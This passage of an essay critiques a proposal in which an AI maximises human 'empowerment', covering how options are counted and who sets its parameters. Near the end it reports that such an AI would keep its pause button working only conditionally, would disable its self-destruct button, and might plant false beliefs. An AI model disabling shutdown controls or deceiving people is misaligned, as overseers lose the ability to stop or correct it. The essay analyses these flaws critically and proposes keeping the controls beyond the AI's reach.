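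*The Long (Self-)Correction* makes a related objection to the long reflection, that humans themselves aren't safe and that more time to think, even with sincere help from AI, may not be enough. The experiments on false answers give this some support, since asking people for reasons sometimes entrenched a mistake. But correcting people requires a standard for what counts as an improvement, and empowerment was supposed to avoid the need for one. It would take less judgment to introduce new abilities starting with those whose effects people can most easily undo. For example, a person could spend a year in an unfamiliar kind of community before making permanent changes to her own mind.

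### Where the helper's judgment goes

An AI that aims to empower people doesn't have to work out what they want, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. But Heitzig and Potham's AI must know how a person would act under each of many goals she might have. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link from goals to behaviour the planner, and it can't be inferred from behaviour alone either, so someone still has to make assumptions about how competent she is.

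These assumptions can greatly affect how many options she gets. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their AI would offer a person about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably she picks the one that fits her goal. With ζ = 2, a β of 3 gives her about 19 options, and a β of 2 gives her about 6. If the AI underestimates the smoker's judgment, it will offer her fewer options and calculate that this makes her more powerful.

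The designers also decide which outcomes count as different. If each of sixteen brands of cigarette counts as a separate outcome, choosing among them is worth 4 bits, while choosing whether to stay in a marriage is worth 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recognize that a list of goals can distort the measure because some goals have many more variations than others. One alternative they suggest is treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states. They also expect disputes over who counts as human.

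So this approach moves the helper's judgment elsewhere, which is an improvement for some of the choices. An idealizing helper decides inside a model of one person and presents the result as what she really wants. Designers can instead publish ζ and ξ in advance and apply the same values to everyone, and people can argue about how much inequality to allow, as they already do about taxes. People would find it harder to contest what counts as a separate outcome, because a large AI system would probably learn this from data, and even its designers might not know how it distinguished one kind of life from another.

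People also need to be able to stop the AI if they think the measure is wrong. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI keeps its pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. It also disables its self-destruct button unless it thinks she is very unlikely to press it. The AI might sometimes even give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such behaviour is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases human power by their measure. But the people most likely to press the button include those who reject the measure, and the AI would use that measure to decide whether to let them.

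Designers could put the pause button and the settings beyond the AI's control, so that it couldn't disable them even to increase human power. The measure of human power would still reflect its designers' values, but people who disliked the results would have a way to change them.
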